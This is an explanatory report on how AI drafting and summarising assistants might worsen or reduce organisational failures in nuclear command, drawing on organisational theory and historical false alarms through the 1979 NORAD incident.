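# How AI planning assistants could worsen or reduce organizational failures in nuclear command

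## What is nuclear command, and what would an AI planning assistant do in it?

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, including planning, monitoring, deciding and directing. In the United States, only the president has the authority to use nuclear weapons. A large body of officers, analysts and engineers supports the president by watching for attacks, choosing targets, writing plans, keeping the forces ready and giving advice in a crisis. These staffs have failed in recurring ways. Errors have spread before anyone could stop them, doubts have been left out of reports as they moved up the chain of command, and armed services have shaped plans to suit their own interests.

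Armed forces are now giving their staffs software that summarises reports and drafts documents, using the same large language models as commercial chatbots. This software might worsen the old organisational failures or help officers catch some of them. Nobody has published a measurement of such software in a real nuclear staff, so any answer has to combine observations from elsewhere with inference about how these staffs work.

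### Authority and the machinery around it

US doctrine distinguishes NC2 from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, facilities and equipment through which leaders carry out NC2. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). NC3 systems are numerous and often old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, with ownership divided among the armed services, commands and defence agencies. Some ran on floppy disks until 2019. According to Breaking Defense's article *ChatNC3* (January 2025), officers in military operations centres may still type in information by hand or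 read it out over secure telephones.

Shanahan lists five functions of NC2. Force management is assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Planning is writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. Situation monitoring is collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using the weapons. Force direction is carrying out their decisions, including an order to stop. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists the same five as functions of NC3, but the difference matters little here. More importantly, Cortino and Murphy (2026) warn in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the five functions look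 distinct in a written description but will blur together in a crisis, when people are working under time pressure with conflicting reports.

An assistant for planners would most directly affect planning, situation monitoring and decision-making, because all three depend on reports, memoranda and briefings. A drafting tool should not be used in force direction, which depends on authenticated orders.

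### Two routes to the president

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General John Hyten told senators at a confirmation hearing that the job of the head of US Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, was to give advice. General Mark Milley, when chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the chain of communication, not the chain of command. Officers need not follow an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Staff therefore influence the decision almost entirely through what they present to the president and what they leave out.

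Most of that material takes months to prepare. Strategic Command, headquartered in Nebraska, has a workforce of 41,000, nearly two thirds of them civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). To guide its planners, the president issues directives, the secretary of defense adds detail, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns both into instructions for commanders. Strategic Command and the regional commands, which are responsible for areas such as Europe or the Pacific, then nominate, vet and select targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how each target would respond to a nuclear explosion and records a vulnerability number in a database. Other specialists match weapons to targets and choose aim points. Finally, force planners fit all this to the available missiles, submarines and aircraft, and work out flight times, sequence and the countries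 a weapon would have to fly over.

Some of the work is arithmetic. The Department of Defense multiplies three probabilities to get a weapon's probability of arrival (PA): the reliability of the weapon system (WSR), its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch (PLS), and its chance of penetrating the defences (PTP). Multiplying again by the probability of damage (PD), the chance that a weapon which arrives will do the required damage, gives the damage expectancy (DE):

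PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

DE = PA × PD

Suppose the first three are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, which are invented figures. The probability of arrival is then about 0.77. If the probability of damage is 0.90, the damage expectancy is about 0.69. Assigning a second weapon to the same target, which planners call layering, raises it to about 0.91 if the two weapons fail independently. Planners often use a different kind of delivery platform for the second weapon.

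Specialised programs do such sums, and a language model would add little to them. The prose around the sums sets out the guidance, the assumptions behind each number, the description of an option and the reasons for preferring it. If a planner notes that the 0.95 holds only if the force has several hours' warning, but a later summary omits the note, the next reader sees the same 0.69 and has no reason to question it.

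The other route takes minutes. Satellites or radars detect what may be a launch. Operators compare the signals with intelligence, confirm them by voice with the sensor sites, and check whether two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, agree. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. An emergency conference then connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman and other military leaders, who give their assessment and explain the options. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take this in and decide.

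The two routes connect through a suitcase carried by a military aide who stays close to the president. It reportedly holds a book of war plans. The president can pick one of them or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. In the fastest case, then, the president would choose among options that planners had worded long before, when no missile was in the air.

Many crises would fall between the ten-minute conference and the long peacetime planning cycle. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, and a nuclear decision that grew out of a conventional war would probably allow that much time. Staffs would spend it updating their assessment of the situation, revising prepared plans and writing new options. An assistant would probably do most of its work in these slower crises and in peacetime. During a ten-minute conference, it could contribute little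 beyond text it had produced earlier.

### What the assistant is

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, usually a word or part of one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the fragment which really came next gets a higher probability. Further training favours replies that human raters or automatic checks score well. In use, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

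P(reply) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | request, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each w is one fragment. The formula has no separate term for whether a sentence is true or how good the evidence for it is. Models write a great deal that is correct, because training makes correct continuations likely on many subjects. But the prose can be equally smooth over strong evidence and weak.

An AI planning assistant uses such a model to help staff officers summarise, draft, compare and check. It has no authority to give orders. Developers usually connect the model to a store of documents so that the software can find relevant reports and add them to the model's input. Some assistants can also run other programs, such as one that looks up which aircraft are available.

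An AI planning assistant is much narrower than "AI in nuclear command", a phrase that also covers a lot of older technology. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades. A program that detects a missile's heat in satellite data has different faults from one that drafts a memorandum, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the other.

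At a public debate in Washington in January 2025, reported by Breaking Defense, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI should help process warning data, because a long-range missile takes at most half an hour to arrive and faster analysis would leave more time for judgment. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, replied that nobody has training data for nuclear war. A warning system might do well for years of peace, win its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. A drafting assistant would have plenty of text about nuclear crises to draw on, from doctrine, history and fiction, but there is no record of nuclear exchanges against which to check its plans, so a reader may struggle to tell a well-written option from a sound one.

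### One task, from reports to briefing

In a hypothetical but ordinary staff job, a rival state has moved some of its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons overnight, and the commander wants options by late afternoon.

By seven in the morning, about sixty reports have arrived: notes on satellite images, intercepted messages, an embassy cable, an assessment from the regional command, and press items. Two officers read them, set aside duplicates, and mark where the reports disagree. An AI assistant could make the first pass in minutes by translating the reports, sorting them by place and time, and listing contradictions.

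The officers then need a two-page summary. One analyst thinks the movement is an annual exercise. Another has noticed that the launchers left without their usual support vehicles. Whoever writes the summary decides how much space to give each view and whether to keep the word "probably". With an AI assistant, the officer would correct a finished draft that the assistant had written.

The staff next prepares courses of action, which are worked-out options to put before a commander or head of state. In this example there are three. The first is to hold the present posture and add surveillance. The second is to disperse some bombers to other airfields. The third is to send another submarine to sea while diplomats ask the rival government for an explanation. An assistant could propose options, fill in forces and timings for each, and compare the options and their risks. A colleague who has not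 worked on the draft might also use the assistant to check it for problems, such as an aircraft that the planners counted twice or an option that conflicts with the president's guidance.

At four o'clock the commander gets a ten-minute briefing with five slides. An assistant could write the slides, the speaker's notes and draft answers to likely questions.

People approve every step in this sequence, including every order that goes out. Today at least two officers read all sixty reports before anyone writes an option. With an assistant, it is possible that on a busy day nobody will have read them all by that point. The assistant could also make the evidence quicker to check, if each sentence on a slide linked to the report behind it and the commander's staff used the links.

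### What armed forces use now

General-purpose language models are already routine in the US military, which offers them through a Pentagon portal called GenAI.mil. The portal had 1.5 million users in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). It offered Google's Gemini first, and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon spent months on security tests before adding ChatGPT to its list of tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Three weeks later, a senior official said the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people are heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

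Thunderforge is closer to a true planning assistant. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with Scale AI as lead contractor. It was meant to give planners AI tools for drafting and wargaming campaigns, starting with US Indo-Pacific Command and US European Command. It is unclear how much their staffs now rely on it.

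Evidence about nuclear staffs is sparser and harder to interpret. In July 2025, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner judged in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that advanced AI was highly likely to be already in the process of being integrated. They pointed to Strategic Command's statement to Congress that year, the first with a section on AI in NC3, in which General Anthony Cotton called AI "central" to modernisation. They also cited work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories. The companies said this work concerned research, the security of nuclear materials and the risks of the models themselves, so it is weak evidence about which AI tools Strategic Command's planners use.

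Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. In March 2026, Strategic Command described AI as "integral" to its mission. Both statements can be true, because a command's mission also includes intelligence, logistics, network defence and office work, and AI could be integral to any of these without being used in war planning. Policy may also have changed in the six months between the statements. Strategic Command did not say which of its tools are language models, so it is unclear from its statement which explanation is right.

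In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that, as of June 2026, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work, although some nuclear projects continued, such as work on NC3 cybersecurity. They added that the military had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. Daniel Boguslaw drew a more alarming conclusion from the same war that month in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, arguing that the AI behind the Iran strikes was now coming to the nuclear arsenal. However, Boguslaw's main concern is software for predicting and pre-empting enemy launches, not for drafting advice.

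Strategic Command's ambitions for AI include staff work. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in Tampa in August 2026 that AI could supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems to model missions quickly, and would not replace humans for key decisions. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also reports him saying that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service. The command seems to want such tools and to have fewer of them than it would like.

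Very little is known about other nuclear states. Saltini and colleagues describe how their command systems differ. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast and ageing network under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware, and could adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. There is almost no public evidence on whether Russian or Chinese nuclear staff draft anything with a language model. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that pledge does not cover staff work. Shanahan's finding of no evidence covered all nuclear states, but it carries less weight for the most secretive ones, where outsiders would be unlikely to see evidence if it existed.

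### The indirect route

Shanahan argues that language models can affect nuclear planning even if no one installs one inside NC3, and that they arguably pose a more immediate and underestimated risk than the systems that most of the debate is about. People outside the nuclear enterprise use these models for ordinary work, and the output shapes wider assessments that feed into nuclear planning, sometimes with nothing to show that a model was involved. A year later, in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) put the same worry first, writing that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true".

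The official description of nuclear planning contains several openings of this kind. Regional commands help to nominate and vet nuclear targets, and Thunderforge was meant to serve the Indo-Pacific and European commands first. According to Cortino and Murphy, situation monitoring draws on field commanders' assessments and open sources as well as secret intelligence. Strategic Command also has reason to gather information widely. Correll said in Tampa that any conflict should now be expected to spread far beyond its region (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). The joint planning of conventional and nuclear forces creates further openings.

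One such path might begin when an analyst at a regional command asks a chatbot to condense forty foreign press articles about a missile exercise. The chatbot's paragraph leaves out that the claim of live warheads came from a single newspaper. The analyst pastes the paragraph into a weekly assessment, a colleague shortens it again, and a planner in Nebraska correctly cites the assessment as the view of the regional command. Everyone has followed the rules, and no one has used an AI system in NC3.

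Secrecy rules may limit this risk, since the Pentagon cleared ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for unclassified work and nuclear plans are highly classified. An officer may still carry an unclassified summary into a classified document, but each transfer gives someone a chance to look at it again. Staffs have also always worked from material of uneven quality, and a tired human analyst could have dropped the same caveat. Shanahan concedes that some of the incremental effects might not differ much from those before AI. AI is more likely to change the scale of the problem. If thousands of analysts condense their reports with the same few models, the same omission can appear in several assessments, and a planner may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

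Shanahan demands that leaders, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure whenever anyone has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear courses of action. Without such a rule, the planner in Nebraska may be unable to tell which sentences came from an analyst and which from a model.

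## Do theories of organizations predict that nuclear command will fail?

In the example of the condensed press articles, everyone followed the rules and a planner was still misled about how strong the evidence was. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether a well-run organisation can stop such small failures from combining into large ones. Charles Perrow of Yale argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally fail however hard their staffs try. Researchers at Berkeley who had watched aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers at work were more hopeful. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear forces.

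Neither theory gives a probability of a nuclear accident. They differ mainly over which remedies work, and an AI planning assistant could strengthen or weaken several of them.

### Perrow's argument

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including its procedures and its operators. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer foresaw, so the safeguards do not fit the situation and the operators cannot tell what is going on. If each step quickly triggers the next, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because the system's own design makes it possible, even if it is very rare.

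His model case was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where much of a reactor core melted in 1979. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four by itself. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours later finally saw the problem.

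Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with linear interactions, such as an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle has no strange effects at the far end. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators did not foresee. This is more likely in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute. Tight coupling means that one step triggers the next so quickly or rigidly that little time or slack remains to stop an error.

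| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices | Universities |

Perrow's chart does not include planning staffs. In peacetime they probably belong closer to universities than to missile-warning centres, because their work has many hidden connections but a planner has time to withdraw a bad draft. Their work becomes more tightly coupled in a crisis, when the commander wants options the same day.

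Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. If they are also complex, they need local discretion too, because only the people close to an unusual combination of faults are likely to understand it. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once, and he found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation. In nuclear command, a junior operator far below the president may be the first to see that a sensor is malfunctioning. A planning staff has a milder form of the problem, because the commander can compare all the options but the analyst who read the embassy cable knows why one of them is weak.

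Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. He recommended that societies make such systems simpler and more loosely coupled, shrink them, or in some cases abandon them.

### What the Berkeley group saw on aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began their research in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied how organisations prone to failure had managed to avoid it. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents.

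Landing a jet on a ship was their most striking case. A hook under the aircraft catches a cable, and crews must set the braking machinery for that aircraft's weight and speed. Too high a setting can tear out the hook, and too low a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe four braking engines that separate teams set by hand, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen for anything out of place. By April 1987, aircraft had landed this way 250,000 times on the carrier Enterprise. Those landings took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

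The school credits this kind of record to four main conditions. Leaders make safety and performance the top priorities, and everyone knows it. Redundancy lets a second person or device catch what the first one misses. Authority is decentralised, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop operations on seeing a danger, and no one punishes a false alarm. That authority depends on the fourth condition, constant training, because almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. When one ship lost just two weeks of its preparation time, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

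The fourth condition is learning from trial and error, but an organisation cannot learn about its worst accidents this way. Rochlin's definition of a high-reliability organisation includes a reluctance to learn by trial and error where the first error might be the last trial. Crews learn instead from small mistakes and near misses, and *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, adds simulation and deliberately imagining failures.

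Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described reliability as a set of habits of attention. These include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, close attention to front-line work, an ability to recover from errors, and deference to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. The reluctance to simplify is hard to reconcile with an assistant used mainly to condense sixty reports into two pages. A list of contradictions in the reports would help staff keep this habit, but only if someone asked for the list and read it.

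### Sagan's test

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses formerly classified archives to document close calls in US nuclear forces. Sagan chose these forces because they should have been an easy case for the high-reliability school. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, and presidents cared intensely about preventing an accidental detonation. The forces were disciplined, well funded and isolated from civilian life. If normal accident theory could explain events even in these forces, it would deserve to be taken seriously elsewhere.

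Sagan examined episodes ranging from the alerts of the Cuban missile crisis to later false warnings. For each one, he checked whether each theory's conditions were present and whether they had affected the outcome. He had first believed that a serious accident was unlikely, that redundancy gave adequate protection and that the organisations learned from their mistakes, but the cases changed his mind.

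One of them involved a safeguard that could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with a large early-warning radar. The Air Force had been keeping a bomber in the air there so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if contact with the radar was lost. The crash scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Sagan argued that if the bomber had hit the base and a weapon had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft watching it at the same time, which would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

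Sagan also made the theory more political. Perrow acknowledges that it had paid too little attention to conflicting interests within an organisation and to the limits on what people can take in under uncertainty. The units that ran the nuclear forces wanted safety, but they also wanted missions, readiness and a good reputation, and they sometimes put these ahead of safety. Their interests also hindered learning. Reporting a near miss honestly could end a career, secrecy kept reports from other units that needed them, and the official account could present an alarming event as proof that the safeguards worked. Sagan argued that these pressures are common even in well-run organisations, whereas a high-reliability theorist could accept the description but say it applies only to badly run ones.

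Military discipline could make things worse, because loyalty to the unit can discourage people from reporting a problem or challenging a superior. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter for anaesthetists, describes a later case from outside the nuclear staffs, in which the American submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel partly because two crew members did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. According to the newsletter, the crew went from high to low reliability within hours. The Berkeley group admired the willingness to speak up on carriers, but submarines belong to the same navy, so that willingness cannot come from naval training alone.

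In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the organisations did worse than the public knew but had "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He blamed their failures on inherent limits to organisational safety and did not think the people were incompetent.

These limits matter for planners because they have even less experience to learn from than the people who handle the weapons. A carrier crew handles eight to ten thousand landings in a deployment, but no staff has ever seen a plan for nuclear war carried out. Perrow cites the sociologist Lee Clarke, who argues that organisations in this position write "fantasy documents", plans based on unrealistic assumptions and extrapolation from minor incidents. Clarke's examples include plans to protect Americans in an all-out nuclear war. A language model would make such documents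 faster to produce and probably easier to read, but it would not improve their assumptions.

### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the central tension in nuclear command the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one goal often undermine the other. A coded lock makes it harder for a rogue officer to use a weapon, but a lost code or a broken communications link could stop a crew from obeying a real order. Giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons lets them act if the president is killed, but it also puts more people in a position to start a war by mistake.

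Aircraft carriers are a poor model for nuclear command in one respect. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a junior sailor has the authority only to stop a landing, not to order one. The pilot can usually go round and try again. Nuclear forces have no equally safe option, because holding fire avoids a mistaken strike but, during a real attack, could mean that retaliation never happens.

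A planning staff is usually better placed, because in peacetime it can hold back a doubtful option overnight with almost no harm. Holding it back does much more harm when time is short and a commander is waiting. Staffs face a version of the same dilemma, because leaders expect them always to have an option ready and never to offer one that rests on bad evidence. An assistant that drafts quickly mostly helps with the first demand. It helps with the second only if someone uses the time saved to check the work.

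### How a warning becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a slower route to failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up on a cold morning in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals for years. At first they treated it as a serious anomaly, because the design did not allow for any damage. They studied it, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, they came to expect the damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the last flight instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers were mostly following the rules, which had gradually come to permit a dangerous launch.

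This is difficult for the high-reliability school because, to the people involved, it looks very much like learning from experience. In both cases people see an anomaly, analyse it, carry on and watch what happens. The difference is whether the good outcomes show that the risk is low or only that it has not yet materialised, and the people involved may not be able to tell. The one practical defence that Vaughan's work offers organisations is to keep the original standard and compare every new anomaly with it.

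Suppose a staff begins by checking every sentence of an assistant's summary against the reports. After a month without serious errors, the officers check one sentence in five, and a few months later they check only the ones that look odd. Each step is reasonable given the record so far, but that record comes from quiet weeks, and officers find fewer errors when they check less. A commander could detect this drift by logging how many source documents officers open per summary and comparing that number with what the original rule required.

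### Three objections

Critics complain that Perrow's theory is almost impossible to refute. If accidents are inevitable but very rare, the theory fits a decade with or without one. Perrow conceded that he might have judged the complexity and tight coupling of some systems by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues add that his chart of systems by complexity and coupling predicts accident rates badly. It places airliners among the most dangerous systems, though they are remarkably safe, and ranks mining fairly low, though its accident record is terrible.

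Perrow answers the point about mining by saying that his theory covers only accidents that grow out of unforeseen interactions, while most mining accidents come from the failure of a single part, which better management could prevent. He also attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger to avoidable mistakes. Excluding these accidents makes the theory more precise but removes most of the famous disasters that seemed to support it. A stronger defence is to measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that did this for the petroleum industry and supported his theory. Researchers could do the same for a planning staff by counting the documents that depend on each source and measuring how long an officer has to withdraw one.

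In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), a response to Sagan, La Porte denied that the two schools were rivals. He said the Berkeley group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never promised that good management could prevent every accident. This is a fair reading of the fieldwork, but it weakens the case for copying those organisations' practices. Roberts concedes that most of the research is on organisations already thought to be reliable. Without a comparison group, nobody can say which of their habits made them safe.

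The schools still give conflicting advice about redundancy. Leveson and colleagues resolve part of the conflict by distinguishing between kinds of failure. Backups help when parts break independently and at random, as they might on a flight deck. They do little against design flaws or common-mode failures, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Challenger's booster had a second seal, which made managers more confident about launching but failed along with the first. Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software mistook an expected vibration in the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines above the surface. The condensed press articles misled the planner in much the same way.

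Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the carrier findings transfer well. The carrier researchers observed peacetime operations, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather, and the crews used technology they knew thoroughly, such as grease pencils for logging radar data. When the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the carrier Carl Vinson, Rochlin and colleagues noted that it could work as intended only if someone entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran, which no single person had. Language models don't need such a catalogue, but they change every few months, so officers would have much less time to learn a given model's faults than a deck crew has to learn its machinery.

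The absence of accidental nuclear war is the hardest evidence to interpret because, taken alone, it is a weak guide to the size of the risk. If the chance of such a war were p each year, and the years were independent, the chance of avoiding one for n years would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 75 years, that is about 47 percent if the annual risk is 1 in 100 and about 93 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. The absence of accidental nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the risks differ by a factor of ten.

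Near misses are more informative, but Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take Sagan's collection of them as proof of either luck or a robust system. Perrow's work on chemical plants shows why there can be many near misses but few disasters. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands, the US government counted 17 American releases in twenty years with the same potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because the other necessary conditions were missing. If wind and an empty street prevented the deaths, the outcome is not evidence that the plant was well managed.

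Disagreements about nuclear command are often about whether an officer's good judgment counts as a success of the organisation. Sagan attributed several narrow escapes to individual common sense and luck. A high-reliability theorist can reply that good training and local discretion are supposed to produce sensible officers. That reply works when the organisation had trained people to doubt the warning and allowed them to act on their doubt, but not when an officer had to go against training or orders to get the right result.

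### What the theories predict about an assistant

A command could test predictions from both theories in exercises, by giving planning staffs a realistic crisis and planting errors in the incoming reports.

Normal accident theory implies that an assistant will add connections that officers cannot see. One model might summarise the reports, draft the options and write the slides, so a mistake in the summary would affect the options and the slides too. The theory therefore predicts that each undetected error will spread into more of a staff's final documents if the staff uses an assistant, and that the difference will grow as deadlines shorten. This prediction is wrong if errors spread no further with an assistant, even under short deadlines. The theory also predicts that some failures will come from pairs of errors that are harmless separately.

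High-reliability theory implies that the assistant's effect will depend on how the staff uses it. Suppose every staff gets the same assistant, but only half regularly practice finding its mistakes, let any junior officer stop a draft without penalty, and hold a review after each exercise. The theory predicts that these staffs will catch more of the hidden errors, and that their lead will grow with each exercise. If they do no better than staffs that simply received the software, the theory's main advice does not work for this technology. Both predictions could come true if training reduces the number of errors that get through but the remaining ones spread further than before.

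## What caused the known false alarms, and what stopped them?

The best records of an error moving through nuclear command come from missile-warning centres. Unlike planning staff, warning officers work from satellite and radar data and have only minutes. But the records describe how false information entered the system, who believed it, which forces moved and what ended the alarm. Nobody has published comparable records about nuclear plans or memoranda.

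The evidence on the five main cases is uneven. Declassified memoranda and two official investigations cover the 1979 and 1980 American alarms. Historians rely mainly on Sagan's research for the 1962 alarm, and on what participants said years later for the two Russian alarms.

### Moorestown, 28 October 1962

On the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were watching for launches from Cuba. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, they told NORAD shortly before nine o'clock that a missile was in flight and would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. A satellite had risen over the horizon while someone was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack.

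The ordinary checks were missing because other radars that should have detected the same missile were not working, and the office that normally told radar crews about passing satellites had other duties during the crisis. The alarm ended within minutes because 9:02 passed with no report of an explosion. The Moorestown crew then worked out what had happened.

The warning is not known to have changed any unit's readiness, but there was little left to change. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was already one step below its highest alert level. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, reports that the false warnings of that crisis stayed virtually unknown for many years.

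### NORAD, 9 November 1979

By 1979 four command posts shared the warning data: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. Officers dealt with suspicious signals through three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the first, called a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined a threat assessment conference. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

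After the false alarms of 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that duty officers had held 147 calls in eighteen months about possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Only four cases reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

One of those four began on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A simulated attack had somehow passed from test software into the live warning display. According to the National Security Archive, newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. After a long investigation, NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

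Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by Odom, a White House military aide. According to the memorandum, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that other sensors contradicted the warning. The satellites and coastal radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

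In those minutes ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Sources disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Brown wrote that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had better access to the facts and was writing in secret, so his version deserves some weight. But official accounts were not always reliable. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written to reassure NATO allies, attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

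It is also unclear who outside the command posts knew. In a message quoted with Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that, according to reports, neither the president nor the defense secretary had been told. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, gives a more dramatic account in his memoirs. In it, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats the story, and UPI (2019) also puts the alarm at 3 a.m.

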